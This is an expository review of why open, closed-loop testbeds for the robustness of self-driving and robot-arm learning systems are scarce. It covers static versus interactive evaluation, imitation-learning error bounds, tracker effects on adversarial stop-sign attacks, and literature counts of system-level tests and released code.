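# Open-source testbeds for the robustness of interactive, simulation-based machine-learning systems: why they are scarce and what a good design requires

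## What an interactive testbed is

An interactive testbed is a set-up, mostly software but sometimes with hardware, in which a machine-learning system acts on an environment and the tester measures the results. It suits systems that move, such as cars, robot arms and drones. Engineers use it, among other things, to study robustness, which is how well a system keeps performing its task when something disturbs its inputs or surroundings. Open testbeds for studying robustness are scarce, and most robustness benchmarks are static, meaning that they score a model on a fixed set of recorded inputs.

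Suppose a self-driving car approaches a STOP sign that someone has put a sticker on. The sticker's pattern makes the car's object detector (the model that finds and names things in the camera image) overlook the sign or mistake it for another. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, lists STOP signs misread as speed-limit signs among the well-known cases. To measure the sticker's effect with a static benchmark, a tester photographs the sign from many distances and angles, runs the detector on each photograph and calculates the share it gets wrong. In an interactive test, the car drives on a track or in a simulator, and the tester records whether it stops.

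*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on the security of self-driving software, defines both kinds of measure for this case. For the detector, it measures the percentage of frames (single camera images) in which the sign is missed, and the highest such percentage over any 50 consecutive frames. For the car, it records how often the car stops, how often it crosses the stop line, and by what distance. It counts stops and crossings separately because a car can cross the line and then stop. In the paper's experiments, the detector's results often did not agree with the car's.

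### The closed loop

In the set of photographs, the detector's answer changes nothing. Image 41 is the same whatever the detector made of image 40. On the road the answer moves the car, and the car's new position determines the next image. Engineers call this a closed loop, and its opposite an open loop. One turn of it goes as follows:

1. The world is in some state: the position and speed of the car, the other traffic, the sign, the light.
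2. The sensors turn part of that state into data, for instance a camera image.
3. The model turns the data into an estimate ("STOP sign, 30 metres ahead") and a decision, or straight into an action.
4. The controller turns the decision into commands for steering, throttle and brake.
5. The actuators, meaning the motor, the brakes and the steering gear, carry the commands out.
6. The car has moved, the world is in a new state, and the loop starts again.

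Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, the founding paper of a driving simulator of that name, put the agent's side of this in two symbols. At each time step *t* the driving agent (the complete program that drives the car) gets an observation $o_t$ and must return an action $a_t$, which consists of three numbers for steering, throttle and brake. With $s_t$ for the state of the world, $h$ for the sensors, $\pi$ for the driving agent and $T$ for the physics, and leaving chance aside, the loop is

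$$o_t = h(s_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t).$$

A static benchmark keeps only the middle equation, and feeds it a list of observations that somebody recorded earlier.

A simple calculation shows how much the other two matter. A car travelling at a steady 30 miles per hour and taking ten images a second moves about 1.3 metres between images, so it takes seven in the last ten metres before the sign. At 10 miles per hour it takes 22. An agent that brakes early therefore gets more close-range images of the sign than one that doesn't, so the car's earlier actions affect how many images the sticker has to work on.

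### The parts of a driving system

The "model" in step 3 is usually several programs in a row.

- **Perception** finds the road, the lanes, the signs and the other road users in the sensor data.
- **Tracking** links the detections from successive images into one object with a history, so that the car does not forget a sign the moment a single frame misses it.
- **Prediction** estimates where the other road users will be in the next few seconds.
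- **Planning** chooses the path and the manoeuvre, such as cruising, stopping or changing lane.
- **Control** turns the planned path into steering, throttle and brake.

Most systems also have a localization module, which estimates the car's position on the map. Some modular systems lack some of these parts. The one Dosovitskiy and colleagues built for their first experiments had no separate stage for tracking or prediction. It consisted of a neural network that labels each pixel of the image, a rule-based planner with five states (one is an emergency stop for hazards), and a standard feedback controller.

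An end-to-end model replaces most or all of this chain with one network that maps sensor data to commands. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained two for comparison, one by imitating about 14 hours of human driving and the other by trial and error over 10 million simulation steps, roughly 12 days of non-stop driving. Both still relied on a route planner, which told every agent whether to turn or go straight at each junction. In 2022 Shen and colleagues wrote that industry relied on modular designs and built end-to-end ones only for demonstration. That is probably out of date, since *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a mapping of 235 studies, describes end-to-end designs as an ordinary alternative without that reservation.

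A system's design determines what a tester can measure. In a modular system, the tester can count the detector's misses. A network that maps images to steering has no separate detector, so the closest static measure is the error in its steering angle.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is an end-to-end model for robot manipulation that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm, trained three small networks with these inputs and outputs. In each network, one part encodes the camera images, a pretrained language model encodes an instruction such as opening a drawer, and another part combines the images over time. The network then outputs the gripper's next movement. No separate module plans the grasp, so a tester has no intermediate plan to inspect.

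### Two quantities

A static benchmark yields an accuracy under disturbance. Let a dataset hold *n* recorded inputs $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, let $x_i^{\delta}$ be the input with the disturbance $\delta$ added, and let *f* be the model. Then

$$A(\delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left[f(x_i^{\delta}) = y_i\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When the output is a number, an average error takes the place of the count. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, use the mean absolute difference between the steering angle that the network predicts and the recorded one. They call this kind of test offline, and the closed-loop kind online.

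An interactive test yields the expected outcome over whole runs. Liu and colleagues give the formula for a robot. A function *g* takes the value 1 if the world is in the goal state (the bowl is in the drawer) and 0 if it is not, a run lasts at most *H* steps, and

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} g(s_t)\right].$$

The expectation is over the starting positions and everything that happens after the robot begins to act. Since the simulator ends a run as soon as the robot reaches the goal, the sum is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so *J* is the probability of success. For a car, the goal could be to stop before the line. Robustness to a disturbance is measured by how far *J* falls when the disturbance is present, and $J_\delta(\pi)$ denotes the value of *J* in that case.

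The inputs in *A* exist before the model runs, whereas the states $s_t$ in *J* depend on $\pi$, so changing the model also changes the inputs it is tested on. An interactive test also gives a less precise estimate from the same number of images, because a run in which the car sees a thousand images gives one outcome, while a thousand separately scored images give a thousand. Dosovitskiy and colleagues ran 25 episodes for each combination of task, town and set of weather conditions. At a success rate near one half, 25 runs leave a standard error of ten percentage points.

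Component-level results measure one model's output, and system-level results measure what the whole system does. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for attacks. A model-level attack aims to cause a wrong or late prediction, while a system-level attack manipulates the vehicle's environment so that the vehicle violates its functional or safety requirements. By these definitions, a sticker that fools the detector has not caused a system-level failure if the car still stops in time.

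### Disturbances, and what the attacker knows

Some disturbances are natural, such as rain, low sun, and puddles that reflect the sky. The first version of CARLA offered 18 combinations of light and weather, and its developers kept two out of training to test how the agents would cope with a cloudy day and with soft rain at sunset. Since nobody picks the weather to make the car fail, it is sensible to average $J_\delta$ over the conditions the car is likely to meet.

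In an adversarial attack, an optimiser or a person chooses the disturbance to make the model fail. The relevant measure is the lowest value of $J_\delta$ over all disturbances available to the attacker. This value is harder to trust than an average because it depends on what the tester allows the attacker to do and on how well the search went. If an attack fails, the system may be robust, or the search may have been poor.

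Shen and colleagues sort attacks by where they enter the system. Of the attacks they surveyed, 63.0% change the car's surroundings, such as the surface of a sign or the shape of an object on the road. Another 27.8% act on a sensor, for instance by shining light at a camera or sending false satellite signals. Only six of the 54 attacks need access to the car's software or to the training of its models. Most attackers want to cause a crash or make the car break a traffic rule, but a few want to leave the car stuck in front of an obstacle that is not there.

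Where an attack enters a simulator also depends on how the attack is programmed. According to *ALLUDE* (2026), a system for evaluating attacks, researchers currently paste adversarial patches onto the rendered image instead of placing them in the simulated scene. A pasted patch does not respond properly to the scene's light or physics, and an attack that works on the image can fail when the patch is an object in the scene.

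Attacks also differ in the access they assume. A white-box attacker has complete knowledge of the system, including the design of the models and the parameters of the sensors. A black-box attacker sees none of the internals and typically prepares the attack on their own model, hoping it will transfer. Gray-box attackers have partial access. In the survey, they never know the model's internal weights, but some see the confidence scores in its output. Shen and colleagues count 66.7% white-box attacks, 24.1% gray-box and 9.3% black-box in papers up to about 2021. White-box access suits a worst-case figure, but that figure doesn't show whether anyone outside the manufacturer could mount the attack.

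### How much of the loop is physical

Robustness in a simulator does not by itself establish robustness in the physical world. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish robustness from the reality gap, which is the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens in the corresponding physical test. A system can be stable under every simulated disturbance even if the simulation represents the road inaccurately.

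Testers therefore replace parts of the simulation with physical ones. With *software in the loop*, the real control software runs against a simulated world on any available computer. With *hardware in the loop*, physical parts such as the on-board computer or the camera run against the simulated world. In a typical example from *FaultGene* (2026), a workstation runs CARLA and sends ten simulated camera images per second over a network cable to the type of small computer that a vehicle might carry. That computer runs the driving software and returns 100 control commands per second, about ten for each image. With *vehicle in the loop*, a physical vehicle moves while some or all of its surroundings are simulated, for instance on an empty track with virtual traffic. *MetAdv* (2025), a platform for adversarial tests of driving systems, supports all three set-ups.

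Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that these names do not specify which components are real. They propose stating this separately for six components: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, the localization, the vehicle's motion, and the computer with its driving software. If a physical computer receives simulated images, for example, the computer is real but the other five components may all be simulated.

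### CARLA and LIBERO

CARLA is an open-source simulator of urban driving. It runs the simulated world as a server, and the driving agent connects to it as a client. The agent sends steering, throttle and brake commands and receives sensor readings. The tester sets the weather, traffic and sensors, and can track collisions and other infractions. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes CARLA as a standard platform for developing and benchmarking driving algorithms. CARLA is still being developed, and a post on the project's site, *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025), announced a direct connection to ROS 2, a widely used framework that lets the programs in a robot exchange messages.

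LIBERO is a collection of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each task has a written instruction, a set of starting layouts and a goal that the simulator can check automatically, such as one object being inside another. Liu and colleagues made it to study how a robot learns one task after another. In their paper, robustness means robustness to the order of the tasks, not to disturbances such as rain or stickers. A test with such disturbances would reuse LIBERO's tasks and its automatic goal check.

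A testbed for robustness should run inference in real time, so that the world keeps moving while the model computes its answer. It should let other groups reproduce the attacks with the same disturbance, scenario and scoring method. It should also provide a route from the simulator to real hardware, first the on-board computer and then a physical vehicle or robot arm.

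## Why a score on single images does not settle what the system does

In theory, a model's errors on single images can either compound or be corrected when the model controls a car or a robot in a closed loop. A wrong action can take the car into a position that the model's training data never covered, where more errors follow. But a later stage of the software, or the next image, can also correct an error before the car has moved far. The outcome depends heavily on when the errors occur, which an average over images doesn't show.

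### How small errors grow

The best-known result on growth comes from imitation learning, in which a model learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the length of the task, because the model's actions influence its later inputs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the bound as follows. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the model picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert gets into. Let a run last *T* steps (*T* counts steps from here on), each with a cost between 0 and 1. If $C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost with the model in control and $C(\pi^*)$ the cost with the expert in control, then

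$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The $\varepsilon$ in this formula is a static score. A tester gets it by replaying the expert's recorded drive to the model and counting the wrong answers.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) contains a short version of the argument. Suppose the model never recovers from its first error. The probability that this error comes at step *t* is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and it spoils the $T-t+1$ steps that are left. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore

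$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\;\le\;\min\{T,\;T^2\varepsilon\}.$$

Suppose an agent makes ten decisions a second and gets one in a thousand wrong. If each error spoiled only its own step, a ten-second drive of 100 steps would lose 0.1 steps on average. If the agent cannot recover, so that every step from the first error onward is lost, the average loss is 4.9 steps, and a drive twice as long loses 18.8, nearly four times as many. If a disturbance then raises the error rate to one in a hundred, accuracy on the static benchmark falls only from 99.9% to 99%, but the expected loss in the ten-second drive rises from 4.9 steps to 37.

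Ross and Bagnell's bound describes the worst case. It is tight, meaning that on some tasks the cost does grow with $T^2$, but in most driving it grows more slowly. Counting actions as right or wrong also works better for a choice such as whether to brake than for a steering angle, which almost never matches the expert's exactly.

If the system can recover, growth is only linear. Suppose the expert took over immediately after a wrong action, and let *u* be the most that the action could then add to the total cost. Ross and colleagues prove that

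$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon'.$$

On a wide, straight road, *u* is small because a good driver corrects a slight swerve within a few steps. With *u* = 5 and an error rate of one in a thousand, the system's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most 0.5 over 100 steps and at most 5 over 1,000 steps. When a robot arm knocks a glass off the table, no later action helps, so *u* is of the order of *T* and the bound is quadratic in *T* again.

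A static score can't supply the error rate $\varepsilon'$ in the linear bound. That rate is an average over the situations that the model itself gets into, so a tester can measure it only by letting the model act. Ross and colleagues built a training method, DAgger, on the same idea. The model drives, an expert supplies the correct action for each situation it reached, and those examples are added to the next round of training. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* adds that in the worst case, even asking an expert for the correct actions in this way gives no improvement over plain copying. That fits the role of *u*, since knowing the right action doesn't help once the glass has fallen.

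### How a tracker absorbs missed detections

In a modular driving system, the detector's output goes to a tracker before it reaches the planner. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual design. The tracker keeps an estimate of each object's position and velocity, predicts where the object should appear in the next frame, and matches new detections to that prediction. It starts a track only after several detections in a row, and deletes it only after a longer run of frames without a match. For a camera with 30 frames per second, the paper cites recommended values of 6 frames to start a track and 60 to delete one, but notes that deployed systems usually use lower values.

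Consider a tracker that deletes a track after 40 consecutive misses, and an attack that makes the detector miss a STOP sign in 90% of frames. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance that a given run of 40 frames contains no detection is

$$0.9^{40} \approx 0.015,$$

or about 1.5%. A longer approach offers more chances for such a run. In 80 frames the probability that one occurs somewhere is 7.4%, which is still low for an attack with a component-level success rate of 90%. The threshold matters a great deal: 5 misses in a row have a probability of 59%, and 60 in a row 0.2%.

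Independence is not a realistic assumption. Whether a detector misses a sign depends on its distance, the viewing angle and the light, and these hardly change between one frame and the next. Misses therefore come in streaks. The same miss rate of 90% is compatible with very different outcomes:

| How the misses fall | Chance that 40 given frames contain no detection |
|---|---|
| The detector finds the sign in exactly every tenth frame | 0% |
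| Each frame is independent | 1.5% |
| After a miss, the next frame is a miss with probability 0.99 | 61% |
| Nine approaches in ten have only misses, the tenth has none | 90% |

An average over frames cannot distinguish these rows. Shen and colleagues' second detector measure, the highest miss rate over any 50 consecutive frames, does better because it is sensitive to streaks of misses.

Jia and colleagues are the source of the often-repeated figure that an attack may fool the detector in up to 98% of frames without affecting the tracking. The figure comes from their threshold of 60 frames. One detection in 60 frames is enough to keep the track, so the detector can miss the object in the other 59, which is 98.3% of them. The figure therefore describes one arrangement of misses and isn't a probability. If misses were independent and occurred at that rate, a given run of 60 frames would contain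 no detections 36% of the time. An attack with a much lower average miss rate can also succeed if its misses are consecutive. For example, 60 misses in a row during an approach of 300 frames give a miss rate of only 20%.

Their own experiment also shows that the tracker's protection is incomplete. They compared two kinds of attack on the detector, using 20 clips of recorded driving. One only made a vehicle disappear from the detections. It succeeded in up to about 25% of cases even when it lasted for fewer frames than the deletion threshold, because the car's heading can change while the vehicle is missing, so that the vehicle reappears away from the tracker's predicted position. The other attack assumed access to the detector's internals and aimed to shift the vehicle's apparent position, which gave its track a false velocity. It succeeded nearly every time when it lasted three consecutive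 frames. The tracker's memory, which compensates for missing detections, can then keep the false track for two seconds, while the real vehicle goes untracked for 0.2 seconds. Because the experiment used recorded video, the results cover the detector and tracker together but not the motion of a car.

The start threshold also makes an attack's effect depend on the distance at which it works, because a tracker can only bridge gaps in a track that already exists. If an attack gives each frame an independent 90% chance of a miss from the moment the sign comes into view, the probability of detecting the sign in any given six consecutive frames is one in a million, and the track probably never starts. The same miss rate at close range, after the tracker has picked up the sign, would rarely delete the track.

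### Distance and braking

Distance can also make a missed detection harmless. As Shen and colleagues point out, a miss may have no consequence while the object is still too far away to require braking. The physics is simple. A car with speed *v* and constant deceleration *a* needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 3 m/s², a fairly gentle deceleration, it needs about 3 m from 10 mph and 30 m from 30 mph. The formula leaves out the time that the software takes to respond, which adds to both distances.

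Suppose an attack hides the sign completely, but only within 10 m of the stop line, and the tracker deletes a track after 40 misses at 30 frames per second, which takes 1.3 seconds. At 10 mph the car covers 6 m in that time. The track disappears 4 m before the line, just before the car would have started to brake, so the car drives through. At 30 mph the car starts braking 30 m from the line and enters the last 10 m at 17 mph. When the track disappears, the car is 2.3 m from the line and moving at about 8 mph. If the planner keeps to the stop it has already planned, the attack has no effect, but if it releases the brake when the track disappears, the car rolls over the line. The attack's score on single images is the same at both speeds.

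The opposite case is an attack that works only at long range. If it hides the sign until the car is 20 m away, a car travelling at 30 mph can still stop in time by braking at 4.5 m/s² instead of 3 m/s². The passengers notice the harder braking, but the car still obeys the sign.

A miss rate averaged over many distances can make an attack look stronger than it is. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed full-size STOP signs with published attack patterns and filmed them on a road in nine distance bands, from 45 m down to 4 m. For one attack on an older detector, YOLO v2, the average miss rate over the nine bands was 71.2%. But beyond 20 m the detector also missed the clean sign, whose average miss rate over the same bands was 66.4%, so the attack accounts for less than five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 m,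 the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the tracker picks up the sign before the car reaches its braking distance, and in their simulator none of the attacks they reproduced led to a missed stop. Two of their assumptions favour that outcome. First, they put the braking distance from 30 mph at about 15 m, which implies a deceleration of 6 m/s², twice the 3 m/s² used above. At 3 m/s², the car would have to brake at 30 m, where YOLO v2 cannot yet detect even a clean sign. Second, they simulated misses by dropping detections at random, at the rate measured for each band. This again treats misses within a band as independent, which makes long streaks of misses rarer than they probably are on a road.

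### Offline and online scores of the same models

The derivations so far concern one sign and one tracker. A more general test is to score many driving models on recorded data, let each one drive, and see whether the two rankings agree. Such studies report a correlation coefficient, which is 0 if there is no linear relation and 1 or −1 if the points lie on a straight line.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, with an automated expert controlling throttle and brake. They compared each network's steering error on recorded drives with how often it reached its destination in a town and weather new to it. For the most common set-up, a single front camera and the mean squared error, the correlation was 0.39. They computed it over only the half of the models with the lower error, which tends to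 reduce a correlation, but a developer would also choose from that half.

| Study | Static measure | Driving measure | Correlation (absolute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | Squared steering error, front camera | Success rate | 0.39 |
| | The same, with noise added to the expert's steering | Success rate | 0.54 |
| | The same, with three cameras | Success rate | 0.77 |
| | Left, straight or right, share wrong | Success rate | 0.65 |
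| | Share of errors that are large relative to the correct angle | Success rate | 0.64 |
| Aich and colleagues | Left, straight or right, share wrong | Driving Score | 0.22 |
| | Share of errors that are large relative to the correct angle | Driving Score | 0.56 |
| | Error weighted by the model's uncertainty | Driving Score | 0.69 |

The improvement from 0.39 to 0.77 agrees with the theory of imitation learning. The two extra cameras faced 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resemble what the car would see after going off course. Adding noise to the expert's steering has a similar effect, because the recording then includes recoveries. Both methods give the dataset more of the situations that the model's own errors would cause.

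Codevilla and colleagues also compared two networks with similar prediction error. One crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trials. A large error in a turn is brief, so it barely changes the average. They also point out that, even with the same average error, a steady bias to one side eventually takes the car off the road, while random errors that cancel out make it weave slightly. However, when they built a measure that adds up errors over successive frames, it correlated no better with success than plain absolute error did.

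In later work on software testing, Ul Haq and colleagues compared the failures that offline and online tests find. They ran more than 700 scenarios with three public steering networks in a commercial simulator, which took about 350 hours. The online test recorded the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane and counted 1.5 m as a safety violation. Many violations occurred in scenarios where the network's prediction error was small, because small errors had accumulated. Every large prediction error coincided with a severe violation. They then searched for conditions, such as road type or weather, under which the offline result would predict the online one and make simulation unnecessary. No condition they found predicted agreement with a probability above 71%.

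This is in slight tension with Codevilla and colleagues, who report that a model with a relatively high error may drive well. The findings can both be true if the "large" errors in one study exceed those of the reasonably good models in the other.

The newest of these comparisons, *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025), has the least encouraging figures for the older measures. It tested 82 models on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km. Its main driving measure was the Driving Score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. The two measures that had done best in 2018, apart from the change of cameras, reached 0.22 and 0.56. The figures from 2018 and 2025 are only loosely comparable, because the 82 models are variants of one design and some had parts of the network randomly switched off during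 the test to widen the range of performance.

Aich and colleagues suggest three reasons for the weak correlation, only one of which is feedback. Recorded driving is mostly uneventful, so the rare moments that cause crashes have little effect on the average. The error measure also counts a predicted path that is one metre too far left the same as one that is a metre too far right, even if there is a car on the left. Better data and better measures could reduce both problems without a closed loop. Aich and colleagues propose giving more weight to errors on images where the model is uncertain, which they estimate from how much its answers vary when random parts of the network are switched off. This raised the correlation to 0.69, and to 0.80 when they estimated uncertainty from several separately trained networks. Because the measure has tuned weights, it still needs to be tested on models that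 were not used in the tuning.

They repeated the comparison with small physical vehicles. On short courses with traffic lights and moving toys as obstacles, the uncertainty-weighted error again had the highest correlations. On longer drives across a pedestrian plaza, the ordinary error in steering and speed correlated better with the Driving Score.

All three studies examine ordinary driving, without an attacker. They show how well a static score ranks models, but not how well a drop in that score under attack predicts a drop in driving performance. The score is probably a weaker predictor under attack, because an attack optimised on single frames directly raises the frame-level error, whether or not it changes how the car drives.

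### When a static benchmark is enough

Some systems have little or no feedback loop. A program that labels recorded footage never influences its next image. A robot arm that photographs a bin once, computes a grasp and carries it out without looking again has almost no loop, so its performance on single images determines most of the result, apart from the physics of the grasp.

Static tests are also useful for developing a single component. Codevilla and colleagues call the separate evaluation of modules such as object detection extremely fruitful, though it applies only to modular systems. A team can use a dataset to learn which of two detectors copes better with rain, but the result doesn't show how well a car using either detector would drive.

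Tests on recorded data can also serve as a filter. If the findings of Ul Haq and colleagues hold for other networks, large errors on recorded data are enough to show that a model is unsafe, and only models with small errors need the half hour of simulation per scenario.

A static test gives a firm answer about the closed loop in one case, when the tester adds the disturbance to every input from a run recorded without it and the system's outputs all stay the same. Because the first output is the same, the car moves to the same position and gets the same next image, and so on to the end of the run. This proves that the disturbance has no effect in that scenario, provided that the simulator is deterministic and the tester has rendered the disturbance correctly. The method works best for outputs such as "sign" or "no sign", since a steering angle nearly always changes a little. Once a single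 output changes, the recorded images may no longer match what the car's camera would capture, so the tester has to run the loop.

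## How rare open testbeds are, and the reasons given

Few researchers who attack driving software test how the attack affects the whole driving system. In their 2022 review, Shen and colleagues found a system-level test in 16 of 63 evaluations (25.4%). The other 47 measured only the output of one component. For camera object detection, the component attacked most often, the share with a system-level test was 7.4%.

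### What the 2022 review counted

Shen and colleagues went through the complete paper lists of the leading venues in security, computer vision, machine learning, AI and robotics for 2017 to 2021, and added a few well-known papers from elsewhere. They included an attack only if its paper addressed how it could reach a car on the road, which ruled out attacks that change the pixels of a digital image without considering who could do so in traffic. They also left out attacks on models that driving systems don't use, such as general image classifiers. A defence had to address a weakness exposed by one of the included attacks. This left 53 papers with 54 attacks and 9 defences, which make up the 63 evaluations. A paper that attacks three components counts three times.

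The selection of papers probably affects the 25.4% in both directions. Researchers who don't consider whether an attack is physically possible are unlikely to test it on a whole car, so the share among all papers on fooling driving models is presumably lower. But the list of venues omits much of automotive engineering, where vehicle tests may be more common.

The percentages imply that 57 of the 63 evaluations reported a component-level result and 16 a system-level one, so only ten reported both. For the rest, the papers don't show whether success against the component carried over to the car, or the reverse.

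Shen and colleagues compare their figure with those from two earlier reviews of neighbouring fields, in which 100% of the attacks on drones and 94% of those on speech systems (programs that transcribe speech or recognise a speaker) had a system-level test. They conclude that research on driving lags behind. The comparison is rough, partly because a speech system has almost no feedback loop. Playing a recording and reading the transcript already tests the whole system, so the 94% is not a share of closed-loop tests. More than half of the drone attacks go through software or a network, such as the radio link to the ground station, and the obvious way to test such an attack is to measure what the drone does. The set of drone attacks is also small, at 19 in one of their comparisons.

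They looked for public code in each paper and on the internet, and found it for 7 of the 34 papers from security conferences and for 1 of the 12 that attack a sensor. These counts don't show whether the code ran or how much of the experiment it covered. For example, the code for an attack on a STOP-sign detector may only generate the sticker, but repeating a closed-loop result also requires the driving software, the scenario and the scoring. Unless the search missed some code, at most seven of those 34 papers therefore had a reusable closed-loop test, and probably fewer.

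### Counts since 2022

The newest figures on sharing come from Lambertenghi and colleagues, who searched a database of scientific literature in May 2026 for peer-reviewed studies, published since 2018, that measure or reduce the reality gap in driving tests. Of the 235 studies they kept, 188 (80%) report no public material, 26 report code, 5 report a dataset and 2 report both. Of the remaining 14, six have an open-source tool, platform or replication package for which the researchers recorded no link, and one released a tool and the data it generates. Three offer demonstration videos or project pages, and four describe data as available without a confirmed release. Counting the seven tools and packages as code raises the share of studies with code from 12% to 15%.

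Most studies in the mapping involve no attacker, so it covers a different literature from the 2022 review. Lambertenghi and colleagues also relied on what each paper reports, so they may have missed code released later. For these reasons the mapping is not evidence that sharing has declined, but it does suggest that the low figure of 2022 was not limited to security research.

The table puts the shares side by side. The first five rows come from the 2022 review and the last from the 2026 mapping.

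| Papers | Share with public code |
|---|---|
| Driving security, from security conferences | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Of these, attacks on sensors | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Of these, all others | 6 of 22 (27%) |
| Driving security, from vision and machine-learning conferences | over 50% |
| Speech systems, from security conferences | 50% |
| Reality gap in driving tests | 28 of 235 (12%) |

Lambertenghi and colleagues also recorded what each of the 235 studies tested. In 37 (16%), it was a complete driving system, from sensing to actuation. Another 89 tested no driving function, because they examined the simulator, the test bench or the simulated traffic. The 37 are not a count of closed-loop tests, since a lane-keeping controller can also run in a closed loop without the rest of the system.

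Another review, *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025), covers 110 studies of corner cases, which are rare and dangerous traffic situations that a driving system may handle badly. None of its eight research questions concerns released code, but some of its findings are relevant to openness. Twelve studies did not name the simulator they used, which makes their results nearly impossible to repeat. About 5% of the studies list a software tool or platform among their main contributions. The reviewers also could not access 18 of the 150 papers they planned to read in full.

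Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, reviewed 237 papers on adversarial attacks and defences up to May 2025. Of the 79 papers on autonomous systems, such as vehicles and robots, four (5%) mainly present a dataset or benchmark. The share is similar among the 158 papers on computer vision in general, where six (4%) do so, so the low number alone doesn't show that benchmarks are especially scarce for autonomous systems. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues also write that few studies rigorously test attacks or defences in a closed loop. They give no figure for this, so it is the judgement of people who know the literature well.

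Three of these four reviews cover driving only. They give little information about robot arms, where researchers may have other habits.

### The price of a vehicle and the work of connecting the parts

The explanations for the scarcity come mostly from the same authors, and few rest on measurements. The most concrete is the price of a car. Shen and colleagues cite about $250,000 per vehicle and consider this unaffordable for most academic groups. The price is a fact, but they infer its effect on what researchers do, and they word the inference cautiously. A group would also need a test site, considerable engineering time, and a way to keep people safe while it tries to make the car fail.

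Cost explains the lack of road tests better than the lack of system-level tests, because a simulator avoids most of these expenses. In one of their comparisons, Shen and colleagues list eight papers with system-level tests in simulation and three with a vehicle, one of which let the software control only the steering. Cost doesn't stop everyone from using a vehicle either. In the mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 76 of 235 studies, nearly a third, used a full-size one, though this is less surprising in a literature that compares simulation with reality. Only nine studies used a small-scale vehicle or robot. If cost were the main obstacle, more studies should have used these cheaper substitutes, unless researchers doubt that the results carry over well to full-size cars.

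The price of a car also doesn't explain why researchers don't release the code for their simulator experiments, since they have already paid for the work by the time the paper appears.

Testing in a simulator mainly requires labour. Someone has to add the disturbance to the simulated scene or sensor data, feed the simulated readings to the driving software in the format it requires, return its commands to the simulated car, and define the scenario and the scoring. Shen and colleagues suggest that this work, together with the cost of vehicles, might explain why system-level tests are uncommon. Much of the work is the same for every attack, so they argue for doing it once for everybody and began building a shared platform, PASS, for that purpose.

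In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested printed patterns against driving agents that already ran in the CARLA simulator, without changing the agents' code. They still had to calculate how a pattern would look to the car's cameras from each position and correct for the simulator's daylight, which washes out colours. They also recorded values such as speed and steering alongside the standard scores. They chose CARLA partly because open driving models for other simulators are rare and building their own agent would have taken a lot of resources.

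The labour explanation rests on the experience of people who did the work, without measurements of hours or money to support it. If connecting the parts holds researchers back, a common interface should lead to more system-level tests. The CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving agents, has provided such an interface since 2019, and Wong and colleagues list nine entries with open code from 2019 to 2023. Only five of the nine date from 2021 or earlier, so the count in the 2022 review came too early to show much of an effect. In 2025 Wong and colleagues still criticised earlier attack papers for testing models in isolation, or for using vehicles and test courses that other groups can't obtain. If they are right, the interface has helped less than hoped. But they describe only selected papers, and a new count like the one in the 2022 review would be better evidence.

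A related explanation is that research groups work separately. Shimanuki and colleagues describe research on corner cases as fragmented across institutions, without a common framework or standard benchmarks. In robotics, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* that researchers in adversarial perception, video generation, driving and robot software often work separately on attacks against machines that predict the results of their actions before they act. Both are opinions, but Lambertenghi and colleagues supply some data. They sorted the 235 studies by which parts of each set-up were simulated and which were real. The most common combination, with everything simulated, appeared in 48 studies. The next three appeared in 12, 11 and 8 studies, and 37 combinations appeared only once. A testbed built for one of these set-ups will fit few of the others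 without changes.

Computing power may be an obstacle too. Shen and colleagues planned a remote service for groups without the hardware to run PASS. But I expect computing power to limit how many tests groups run more than whether they test at all, because groups that optimise attacks on neural networks usually already have a graphics processor.

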